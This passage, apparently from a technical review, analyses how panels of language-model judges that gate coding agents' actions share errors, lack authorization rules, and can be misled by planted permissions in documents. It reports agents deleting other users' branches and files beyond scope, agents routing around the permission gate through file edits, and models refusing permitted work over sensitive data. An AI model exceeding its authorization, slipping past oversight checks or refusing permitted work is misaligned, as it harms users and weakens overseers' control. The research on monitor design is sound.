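Kohli gained much less from changing how the judges' votes were combined. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Another weights judges by their accuracy on labeled items. Neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one on any dataset. On MNLI, weighting by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 percent, and Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7. A third method chose weights to offset the correlations between judges. It closed 21 percent of the gap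 on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2 percent.

The two sets of results are compatible. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting both assume that judges err independently, so they can't correct for shared errors, and Kohli did not try an Ising model. Kohli's conclusion that the judges, not the algorithm, are the bottleneck is therefore too broad for what the study tested. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their method with other ways of voting, not with the best single judge, which matched or beat nearly every rule in Kohli's study.

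A gate would also give an Ising model much less to learn from. With six judges, the fullest version estimates 6 tendencies and 15 couplings for dangerous actions, and as many again for acceptable ones. The experiments trained on 1,000 to 3,000 items, and the toxicity and summary data contained plenty of examples of both answers. If 20 actions in 1,000 are dangerous, 3,000 actions include only 60 dangerous ones, and nobody has labeled them. A developer could add known dangerous actions to the training data, but the estimated couplings would then depend on how closely those actions resembled the dangerous ones the gate would actually see.

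Better aggregation helps least with the dangerous actions that every judge allows. In the three-judge example with shared errors, the panel unanimously allows about 878 of the 1,000 actions, and 1.7 of those are dangerous. Because the votes are identical, a rule that uses only votes has to treat all 878 alike. A person checking them at random would read about 500 to find one dangerous action. It takes much less work to run the judges on actions that people have already labeled as dangerous and count how many the whole panel allows.

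## Why models from different makers share errors, and when mixing them helps

The nine judges in Kohli's study were equivalent to only about two independent votes, even though they came from seven model families and competing companies trained them separately. Whether a developer can do better by choosing the mix more carefully depends on why the models fail on the same cases.

### Four possible causes

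Suppose judges from three companies all allow the branch deletion. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The companies trained their models on much of the same public text, including tutorials in which deleting branches by pattern is routine.
- The models have similar architectures, and the companies tuned them in similar ways to be helpful, so all three read "clean up" generously.
- Accurate models have few mistakes left, and the ones that remain tend to be the same.
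- The request is so vague that any reader, human or model, would often misjudge it.

How to reduce shared errors depends on their cause. If they come from shared training text, a judge trained on different text would help. If they come from similar tuning, a judge tuned differently might help. If models' errors become more alike as the models become more accurate, mixing them will help less with each new generation. If a case is hard for everyone, another model will probably get it wrong too.

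Each cause also calls for a different comparison:

| Cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Models with one architecture, trained on separate collections of text |
| Architecture and tuning | Models trained on the same text with different architectures, or one model before and after tuning |
| Convergence | Pairs from different companies at several levels of accuracy, corrected for chance agreement |
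| Difficulty | Pairs of models on cases that are equally hard |

The first comparison is expensive, and companies rarely disclose their training text, so researchers mostly compare finished models. Those studies can provide some evidence about the other three causes but little about the first.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared prompts, a shared base model and shared training as sources of correlated errors among judges. The prompt is the easiest of these to change, but rewording the question hardly changed the number of effective votes in Kohli's study.

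### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the paper measures how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

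On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally plausible, which is seldom true of a well-written question. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models that answered correctly appear to share an error. Some of the excess agreement therefore probably comes from the questions. The measure also doesn't apply directly to a gate with two verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong always agree. The measure is better evidence that models make mistakes for similar reasons than of how often they would miss the same dangerous action.

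Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement depends on what two models have in common. The first row below gives the estimate for two models of average accuracy that share none of the listed traits, and the other rows give the percentage points to add to it.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
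| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Models from the same company agree more when they err, but the increase is modest compared with the agreement already found between models from different companies. On Helm, two accurate models from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 74 percent of the questions they both got wrong, while two average models from the same company would do so for about 62 percent. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again had more correlated errors, but the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from chance.

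A company's name can also be a poor guide to where a model came from. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

### A measure that corrects for chance

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so a fair test of convergence has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure for this called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It starts from the probability that each model gives to each answer option *o*:

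observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, two independent models would agree this often:

expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. CAPA is the share of the possible extra agreement that actually occurs:

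CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

CAPA is 0 for independent models and at most 1. For example, two of Yang's judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions, including 5.2 percent that both missed. They agreed on 89.3 percent of the dangerous actions. Independent judges with the same error rates would have agreed on 81.1 percent, so the pair's CAPA is 0.43. When there are only two possible verdicts and the judges have equal error rates, CAPA equals the correlation between their errors.

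Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. On two sets of hard questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of this trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that tuning contributes to it. Mamba models, whose architecture differs from the usual one, did not seem to add much diversity.

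This is decent evidence that models converge, but it doesn't explain why. More accurate models might be more alike because their developers trained them on more of the same text, and neither study rules that out.

### How much is due to hard cases

Yang tried to separate difficulty from other causes of the misses that judges share when they check agents' actions. For each pair of judges, Yang rated an action's difficulty by how many of the other checkers missed it, then calculated how much of the pair's excess joint misses this difficulty explained. It explained 54 to 62 percent when the other checkers were the remaining two judges, and 32 to 48 percent when they also included the hand-written rules. The figure within each range depends on whether an escalation counts as a miss.

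Yang concludes that the data can't determine the share. Other language models rated the difficulty, so a blind spot common to all language models makes an action look "hard". The rules mostly missed different actions than the models did, so many of the actions the models missed seem to be hard for language models in particular.

A correlation can also look like a shared weakness when it mainly reflects the test. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around a chatbot. When they ran the same test twice with no safeguard, the outcomes of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. Of the 21 pairs of safeguards, 16 had a correlation no higher than that, and the other five exceeded it by at most 0.026, well within the measurement's uncertainty. Some test cases got through more easily than others, with or without a safeguard.

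A developer comparing judges needs a baseline, such as the correlation between two runs of the same judge on the same actions. If a judge from another company is just as correlated with the first judge, adding it helps little more than running the first judge again.

Even different kinds of judge can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on tasks that did not involve agents' actions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Possible reasons include literal reading, unwritten conventions, shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but the data are not enough to distinguish between them.

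### When the judge shares the agent's errors

A judge can also share errors with the agent it judges. Suppose an agent treats every branch with "old" in its name as finished work and proposes deleting them all. A judge that makes the same mistake will give the deletion a low risk score. This can happen even with a single judge, so it is a separate problem from errors shared between judges.

It also means that a judge's miss rate on a general test can be too optimistic. Say a judge misses 15 percent of dangerous actions collected from many sources. If 30 percent of the agent's own mistakes come from assumptions that the judge shares, and the judge misses all of those, its miss rate on that agent's mistakes is

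0.3 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.405

Kim and colleagues found this effect when models graded answers by comparing them with their own. Every judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. In several cases the overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had gotten wrong.

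Goel and colleagues tested whether choosing a judge from another company solves the problem. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing reference answers. The scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the CAPA between judge and model. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models should get higher scores and are also more similar to a good judge. After correcting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama got 51 percent right on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen got 41 percent. The favoritism extended to similar models from other families, so choosing a judge from another company is not enough to prevent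 it.

Studies of agents are less consistent. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), a Qwen judge and a GLM judge graded records of agents using tools. The Qwen judge was stricter than the GLM judge by 6.0 percentage points for Qwen agents and 6.2 points for the others, so it showed no real favoritism toward Qwen agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had four judges assess agents' conversations in airline and retail settings. Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient toward failures by a Claude agent, and GPT-6 Sol was lenient toward failures by GPT-4o. But GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, was harsh toward GPT-4o. With only two agents, the study couldn't separate favoritism within a model family from differences in ability.

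Both studies graded completed work, so they are only indirect evidence about a gate that scores actions before they run. Yang's test doesn't measure the effect either, because no agent proposed the test's dangerous actions while doing a task. A developer could measure it by comparing how often the judge misses the agent's own past mistakes with how often it misses other dangerous actions.

### One model voting several times

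The least diverse panel is one model that votes repeatedly. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, tested this with GPT-5.4 judging an agent's proposed actions. They report an "unsafe action rate", which is the share of unsafe tasks in which the action ran, or the miss rate by task. The three judges below assessed the same 200 tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of how agents handle untrusted content.

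| Judge | Miss rate | Acceptable tasks stopped | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict with structured reasoning | 85.5% | 14.3% | 4.4 seconds |
| Majority of five verdicts | 87.6% | 0% | 42.9 seconds |
| One verdict, then a prompt to reconsider | 79.3% | 28.6% | 15.1 seconds |

The percentages imply 193 unsafe tasks and only 7 acceptable ones. The false-block rates in the third column therefore represent one, zero and two tasks, too few to compare. The miss rates are more reliable. Five votes missed 169 unsafe tasks and took almost ten times as long as a single vote, which missed 165.

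Independent votes would not have helped here either, because if five independent judges each miss 85.5 percent, their majority misses about 98 percent. The observed miss rate stayed close to the single judge's, as expected if the five votes were nearly always the same. In Watts and Sokol's password test, six copies of one model also missed about as many unsafe replies as one copy did.

These miss rates are far higher than those in Yang's test, perhaps because the judges could not tell which claims came from a trustworthy source. Zhang and colleagues had another model assess whether 150 claims had trusted support, using only the text of the claims. Its answers matched the evidence-based labels only a third of the time. Asking the judge to reconsider reduced misses, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the judge becoming more suspicious of everything, including acceptable tasks.

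Copies of one model can still make the same errors when given different roles. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which three medical "specialists" running on the same model gave the same wrong answer and justified it with the same association between diseases. In another case, the different roles did lead to disagreement. Only the radiology specialist detected enlarged ventricles in a brain image, but the system's final answer followed the other two.

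### Mixed panels of small models

A fair test of mixing compares a panel of different models with an equally large panel of copies of one model. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this with small judges that labeled chatbots' replies, not agents' actions, as harmful or safe. It tested all 20 possible panels of three drawn from six open models of different families, using the majority rule. The uniform panel was three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, with some randomness in their answers. Each mixed figure in the table is the median of the 20 panels.

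| Chatbot | Misses, mixed | Misses, uniform | False alarms, mixed | False alarms, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 56.4% | 50.4% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 58.6% | 48.6% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Phi-4 | 78.4% | 69.4% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% | 62.1% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.8% | 63.4% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

The typical mixed panel did not reduce both kinds of error for any of the five chatbots. For the first three, it gave fewer false alarms but missed more harmful replies. For the two Qwen chatbots, it missed fewer harmful replies but gave more false alarms. Some of these trades are good, such as the one on Qwen3.5-9B, where misses fell by half and false alarms rose by 8 per 100 safe replies. But a developer can often make such a trade with a single judge by changing its threshold.

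The experiment also cannot separate the effect of mixing from the choice of models, because the only uniform panel used Llama. Three copies of a better judge might have beaten most of the mixed panels. The labels came from a large Qwen model, and half of the mixed panels included a smaller Qwen model, so some of the agreement with the labels may reflect errors that the two Qwen models share.

Mixing helps when one model makes an error that the others don't share. For example, one prompt asked for a story in which girls humiliate a sexist boy. The large Qwen model labeled the reply harmful, but all three copies of Llama labeled it safe. On a mixed panel, Llama again labeled it safe, but Qwen and Gemma outvoted it.

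Mixing judges can also help when they are biased in opposite directions. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the four judges' distortions partly canceled out. When at least three had to accept a conversation, the panel's estimate of the gap between the two agents was off by 2.7 percentage points in the airline setting and 0.5 in retail. But the judges split evenly on 27 percent of conversations, and counting those ties as acceptances exaggerated the retail gap by 8.3 points.

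Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that, for a fixed mix of actions, no ensemble can achieve a better trade-off between misses and false blocks than its information allows. Adding models can bring a panel closer to that limit but can't supply a fact that none of the judges received.

### Mixed panels on agents' actions

Very few studies have tested judges from several makers on agents' proposed actions and counted the misses they shared. Yang's is the main one. Ullah and Serwadda's panels also mixed makers, but they judged database queries instead.

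Yang's panel had three Claude models and GPT-5.5. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, assessed 431 of the 560 dangerous actions. The table again gives the number of independent judges that would produce the observed joint miss rate, so two fully independent judges would score 2. It counts an escalation as a miss.

| Pair | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 1.22 to 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and a Claude model | 1.34 to 1.44 |
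| DeepSeek and a Claude model | 1.32 to 1.34 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 | 1.26 |
| Hand-written rules and a Claude model or GPT-5.5 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

Choosing a judge from another company did little to make its errors more independent. GPT-5.5 looks slightly more independent of the Claude models than they are of one another, but it assessed actions in batches of 90, while the Claude models assessed them in batches of 10. DeepSeek assessed them one at a time, with its model version recorded, and was hardly more independent of the Claude models. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models were no more independent of each other than a pair of Claude models, even though the two companies have no obvious connection.

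The rules, which only match patterns in the text of a command, made a much larger difference. The three Claude models all failed to stop the same 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding GPT-5.5 would have stopped 13 of those, and adding the rules would have stopped 28. But if escalations count as catches, the rules would have caught 22 actions and GPT-5.5 would have caught 21.

Yang's data probably make the rules look better than they are, because the rules' developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three collections of actions. On the third collection, which covers cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. On risky scripts from another research team, all the checkers missed more than half, and when a rule set was paired with a judge, their errors were only about midway between fully shared and fully independent.

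A checker's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it adds to other checkers. When Yang added patterns for cloud services to the rules, their miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But the larger rule set stopped none of the actions that both the three-judge panels and the original rules had let through. Nearly all the new catches were actions that every judge already blocked.

Mixing models can still help with particular kinds of mistake. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into 416 records of agents working with patients' health data and gave them to six judges. Each judge reviewed the finished work individually. Only MedGemma, a medical model, missed potentially dangerous overdoses, so any of the other five could have corrected it in a panel with a veto rule. A panel would probably help less with misreported clinical values, such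 as a wrong test result, which were the hardest errors to detect.

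## When every judge lacks the same information

Judges can also fail together simply because they all lack the same information, even if their training differs. If an action is acceptable only under a rule that nobody has given them, such as whose branches the agent may delete, then a Claude model, a GPT model and a Qwen model all cannot reliably tell whether it is acceptable. Adding a model from another company would not supply the missing rule.

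### Dangerous and unauthorized are different things

Suppose the agent in the branch example proposes a narrower command, which deletes a single branch called "login-fix" from the shared server. The command is acceptable if the programmer created that branch but not if a colleague did, even though it destroys the same amount of work in both cases. The difference is whether the branch falls within the *authorization scope*, the set of things the user has permitted the agent to change.

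Danger and authorization can come apart in either direction:

| | Inside the authorization scope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Deleting the user's own merged branch | Deleting a colleague's merged branch |
| Serious harm | Deleting the user's own unmerged work after a clear request | Deleting a colleague's unmerged work |

A judge that looks only for danger will tend to allow forbidden actions that look safe and block permitted actions that look dangerous. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with operations such as refunds and code deployments. Each operation was paired with four sets of evidence about permission, two that allowed it and two that did not, so a judge could not tell from the operation alone whether it was permitted. Qwen3Guard, a model trained to separate safe content from unsafe content, allowed the operation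 in all 80 permitted cases but also in 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

When the judges do not receive the rule or the owner's name, the consequence follows from simple arithmetic. The input is the same whether the branch belongs to the user or to a colleague, so a judge blocks both with the same probability, *q*. It misses 1 − *q* of the colleagues' branches and wrongly blocks *q* of the user's own:

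miss rate + false-block rate = (1 − q) + q = 1

A panel has the same problem whatever its combination rule, even if its judges are fully independent. If three independent judges each block 30 percent of such commands at random, a veto rule blocks 65.7 percent of harmful and harmless commands alike, so it misses 34.3 percent of the harmful ones. A majority rule blocks 21.6 percent of both and misses 78.4 percent of the harmful ones.

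### Three products and the rules nobody stated

Yang and colleagues measured this problem in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent worked through 128 operations tasks, in which a user asked it to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or branches. A reference answer for each task listed the items the agent could change. Yang and colleagues added 244 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo and recorded each action that reached a product's judge and what the judge decided. Each judge worked alone and assessed only its own product's agent.

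| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 91% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 103% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 111% |

All three sums are close to 100 percent, as they would be if the judges blocked actions without regard to scope. None of the judges blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones, though the samples are small. The table covers only the operations tasks. The cases with planted instructions produced no out-of-scope actions for the judges to miss, so they gave only false-block rates, of about 12, 0.7 and 13 percent.

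In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The reference answer permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention owners. The agent proposed deleting someone else's file, and the judge allowed it. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. These rules concerned who owned an item, which software component it belonged to, and which environment it was in, such as development or production.

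It is debatable whether these were the judges' mistakes. A sensible colleague would probably leave other people's files alone without being told, or would ask. Anthropic similarly instructs its judge to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples of an action to block, an agent is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name, which could be someone else's. By that standard, Claude Code's judge should have blocked more. But a judge that blocks every choice the agent makes for itself also blocks the correct ones, and Claude Code's judge was already blocking 37 percent of the authorized actions. When the request doesn't make the limits clear, it is better to ask the user.

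### What happened when the judges received the rule

Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request. For the experiment files, it allowed deletion only of files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to the "auth" component. They sent the recorded actions to the same judges again without running anything. The judges also reassessed the original requests, so the starting rates differ slightly from those above.

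| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stricter threshold would have reduced misses and increased false blocks. Here both fell, which means that the judges had become better at telling the two kinds of action apart. (The drop in Codex's false blocks could just about be chance.)

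More capable judges did not achieve this. With the original requests, replacing the Codex judge with a stronger OpenAI model raised its misses from 77 to 82 of 84, and a stronger Qwen model raised Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell only because the stronger Claude model refused to answer, which the product treats as a block. Yang and colleagues also gave nine models the same 227 actions under one procedure. The models' miss rates ranged from 29 to 87 percent, and the setup that best separated authorized from unauthorized actions still missed 29 percent of the unauthorized ones and blocked 30 percent of the authorized ones.

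The common procedure also shows how a rule and a fact depend on each other. The table gives the miss rates pooled across all models.

| What the judge received | Original request | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs as well | 62% | 2% |
| Current details of each target as well | 59% | 1% |

Without the rule, more context did not reduce misses overall, although false blocks fell from 25 to 16 percent. The fact that a job belongs to Bob helps a judge only if the judge has also been told that Bob's jobs are off limits.

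The rule alone did not help the judges when a command identified its target only by a code, such as a job number. With the rule but not the tool outputs, they missed 60 percent of the out-of-scope job cancellations, about the same as the 55 percent they missed without the rule. When they also had the outputs, which showed who owned each job, they missed 4 percent.

These results are a best case, because the added sentences came from the reference answers that also determined the labels. The sentences stated general conditions rather than listing the permitted items, but they were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues did not test the partial or outdated rules that real users might write. The tasks also left limits unstated on purpose, so the products probably miss a smaller share of out-of-scope actions in ordinary work.

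A stated rule also has to affect the decision. In one run with the rules included, the Codex judge rated the user's authorization as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. For 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. These approvals follow from the Codex policy, which lets a medium-risk action run without strong authorization. More judges applying the same policy would probably approve many of the same actions. To enforce the rule, a developer has to make low authorization enough on its own to block or escalate an action.

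Stating the rule helped the agents more than the judges. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentences, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with an out-of-scope change. The share of tasks that finished in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code, from 34 to 99 percent for Codex, and from 21 to 49 percent for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

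### Edits that never reach a judge

The 128 tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of Claude Code's auto mode. The tasks varied in how specific the request was, how many items its wording could cover, and whether it concerned a low-impact or a high-impact environment. For job cancellation, the most specific request named the job, while the vaguest said only that some stale jobs "could use attention". The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

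| | All actions | Reached the judge | File edits that skipped the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 253 | 160 | 93 |
| Out of scope | 142 | 91 | 51 |
| Miss rate | 81.0% | 70.3% | 100% |
| False-block rate | 19.8% | 31.9% | 0% |

The agent made these edits when it could not find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data. Instead, it removed the entry from the file in the project folder that listed the jobs or the data. Claude Code exempts such edits because version control keeps the old text, but if the file controls a running system, restoring the text may not undo what happened in the meantime.

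A panel of any size would have missed all 51 out-of-scope edits, because none of them reached the gate. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that the gap remained in a later version of Claude Code. However, the simulated environment made such edits unusually likely, because it kept its operational records inside the project folder and some of the usual commands were hard for the agent to find.

For the actions that did reach the judge, the two error rates again add up to about 100 percent. Higher stakes made auto mode more cautious but no more accurate. When a task moved from the low-impact to the high-impact environment, the share of out-of-scope actions that auto mode blocked rose from 12 to 25 percent, while the share of authorized actions that it blocked rose from 9 to 35 percent. (These figures include the edits.)

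The judge also seemed to react more to how much a command would change than to whose property it would affect. Auto mode missed 94.4 percent of out-of-scope actions when the request named a single item and 77.6 percent when the wording was broadest. Part of that difference comes from the mix of tasks, but it makes sense that deleting one colleague's branch looks routine while deleting six branches draws attention.

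These results are compatible with Anthropic's own miss rate of 17 percent. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items with similar names side by side, which makes the test much harder than ordinary work. The action labels also came from a language model, although a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44.

Vague requests create more of these hard cases, because agents tend to guess when they could ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on operations tasks that left some details open. The agents crossed at least one limit in between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of runs. They were barely less willing to act when the wording suggested that an action would have wide effects.

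### How well models apply a rule they have

Jing and colleagues ran one of the few tests of a real panel in which every judge had the rule. They took 1,215 access requests from public examples for two permission systems, OpenFGA and Cedar. In a typical request, the question is whether a person may view a certain folder. Each judge saw the policy, the request and the current state of the system. The permission software's own decision was used as the correct answer. The panels used the veto rule.

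| Judges | Forbidden requests allowed, of 448 | Permitted requests blocked, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 10 |
| Safeguard, an open OpenAI model | 12 | 179 |
| Both Qwen models | 1 | 119 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 181 |
| All three | 0 | 265 |

Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request, so a panel had little to improve. Adding Safeguard removed that error but blocked 171 more permitted requests, which is worthwhile on this mix only if a wrong approval is at least 171 times as harmful as blocking a permitted request. The weaker Qwen model benefited much more from a second judge: adding Qwen3.5-27B removed 260 wrong approvals and blocked only 8 more permitted requests.

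The test used short questions with formal answers, and some of the public examples may have been in the models' training data, so proposed commands are probably harder to judge. But the test does separate two possible causes of a high miss rate. A better judge can help if the current one does badly even with the rule. If the judge does badly because it lacks the rule, as in most of Yang and colleagues' cases, a better judge would also have little information to go on.

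Counting blocks can also make a judge look better at following a rule than it is. In one setup, Qwen3.5-9B stopped all 80 forbidden operations in the test with paired evidence, but the software blocked 58 of them by default because it could not read the model's answer.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea of paired cases to agents that decide for themselves whether to act, without a separate judge. In each of 135 pairs, a request was permitted in one version and forbidden in the other. In one pair, a memo asked the agent to email a list of a client's contacts. The memo came from a verified colleague in one version and an unverified outsider in the other. A model passed only if it acted in the permitted version and not in the forbidden one.

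When the ten models saw neither the author nor the user's permissions, they passed 5.8 percent of the pairs. The two versions in each pair then looked identical, so those passes came from random variation in the models' output. When the models saw both, they passed 49 percent. The share of forbidden requests they declined rose from 40 to 86 percent, but they still completed only about 62 percent of the permitted ones.

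In some of the remaining failures, the model confused danger with authorization. Siu and colleagues examined 500 cases in which a model had failed to carry out a permitted request. In 22 percent, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, and did not mention permissions. A judge that did the same would block authorized work no matter how clearly the user had stated the rule.

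Clearer rules also helped models built specifically for gates. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) gave 23 models written rules about actions such as permanently deleting data. Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover helped the models catch 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points more of the violations, and 21 of the 23 raised fewer false alarms. Beno works for a company that sells such a gate. The examples also drew on the rulebook used to assign the labels, so the caveat about the answer key applies here too.

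Beno also gives an example of failure caused by missing input. When the software cut long actions off after the first 16 kilobytes, ten models that had caught every violation in those actions all fell to exactly 65.2 percent. The sample contained only 20 actions, but ten models would be unlikely to reach the same figure if they had failed for different reasons.

### How much should a judge see?

A judge could receive the proposed action alone, or the whole session up to that point. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) compared five amounts of context on 4,897 tool calls by agents doing penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to attack its systems within agreed limits. The tasks tempted the agents to cross those limits. Five professional penetration testers labeled every call as inside or outside the limits. Their majority label counted as correct, and it marked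 7.7 percent of the calls as violations.

The experts all gave the same label to 88.1 percent of the calls. Most calls were plainly acceptable, so much of this agreement would have arisen by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, corrects for chance agreement and was 0.64.

Caldwell and colleagues also scored each expert against the majority of the others, using a measure called F1:

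F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*P* is the share of flagged calls that were violations, and *R* is the share of violations that were flagged. The experts averaged 0.78, with individual scores from 0.63 to 0.89. That average is a more realistic target for a judge than a perfect score. The table gives the share of violations caught, followed by F1, for three of the eight judges.

| What the judge read | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
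|---|---|---|---|
| General policy and the action | 0.0%, 0.000 | 1.6%, 0.031 | 0.5%, 0.011 |
| User's request as well | 78.8%, 0.533 | 94.2%, 0.547 | 80.8%, 0.553 |
| Earlier tool calls as well | 87.2%, 0.637 | 86.0%, 0.587 | 42.8%, 0.494 |
| Summaries of tool outputs as well | 86.3%, 0.639 | 85.5%, 0.585 | 40.3%, 0.480 |
| Whole session, with the agent's reasoning | 86.2%, 0.656 | 84.1%, 0.595 | 43.6%, 0.498 |

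Without the user's request, seven of the eight judges caught fewer than 5 percent of the violations. These models came from several companies but failed together because they all lacked the request. The general policy could not replace it because each client had different limits.

Context beyond the request had mixed effects. GLM-5.2 improved on both measures, but Sonnet 4.6 caught only about half as many violations with the agent's earlier tool calls in view, perhaps because a step looks more reasonable when it follows similar ones. Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge in auto mode when Anthropic published that mode's error rates, but ScopeJudge used different instructions, so the 42.8 percent figure does not apply to auto mode.

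Anthropic's own experiments also supported giving the judge a short transcript. The judge did worse on the test of overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tool outputs. When it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Besides accuracy, another reason to withhold text is that an agent's claim that a branch is its own, or a hostile web page, could mislead the judge. But without tool outputs, the judge can't verify some targets of the agent's actions. If the user never mentioned job abc123, for example, the judge can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

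How often hostile text succeeds depends on the model. Siu and colleagues planted false permissions and false statements of authorship inside documents, and the ten models they tested, which were acting as agents rather than judges, followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of 15 false permissions. Caldwell and colleagues did not test attacks on their judges, so the benefits of tool outputs in their table could shrink when someone tries to mislead the judge.

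A developer could give one judge on a panel the tool outputs, so that it can identify the target, and show another only the user's messages and the tool calls. A false permission in a web page might persuade the first judge, but the second would not see it and could still block the action under the veto rule. However, the second judge would have to guess whenever only the outputs showed who owned the target. The panel would then either miss those cases during an attack or block many acceptable actions the rest of the time. None of these studies tested such a panel.

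### Looking up the facts with code

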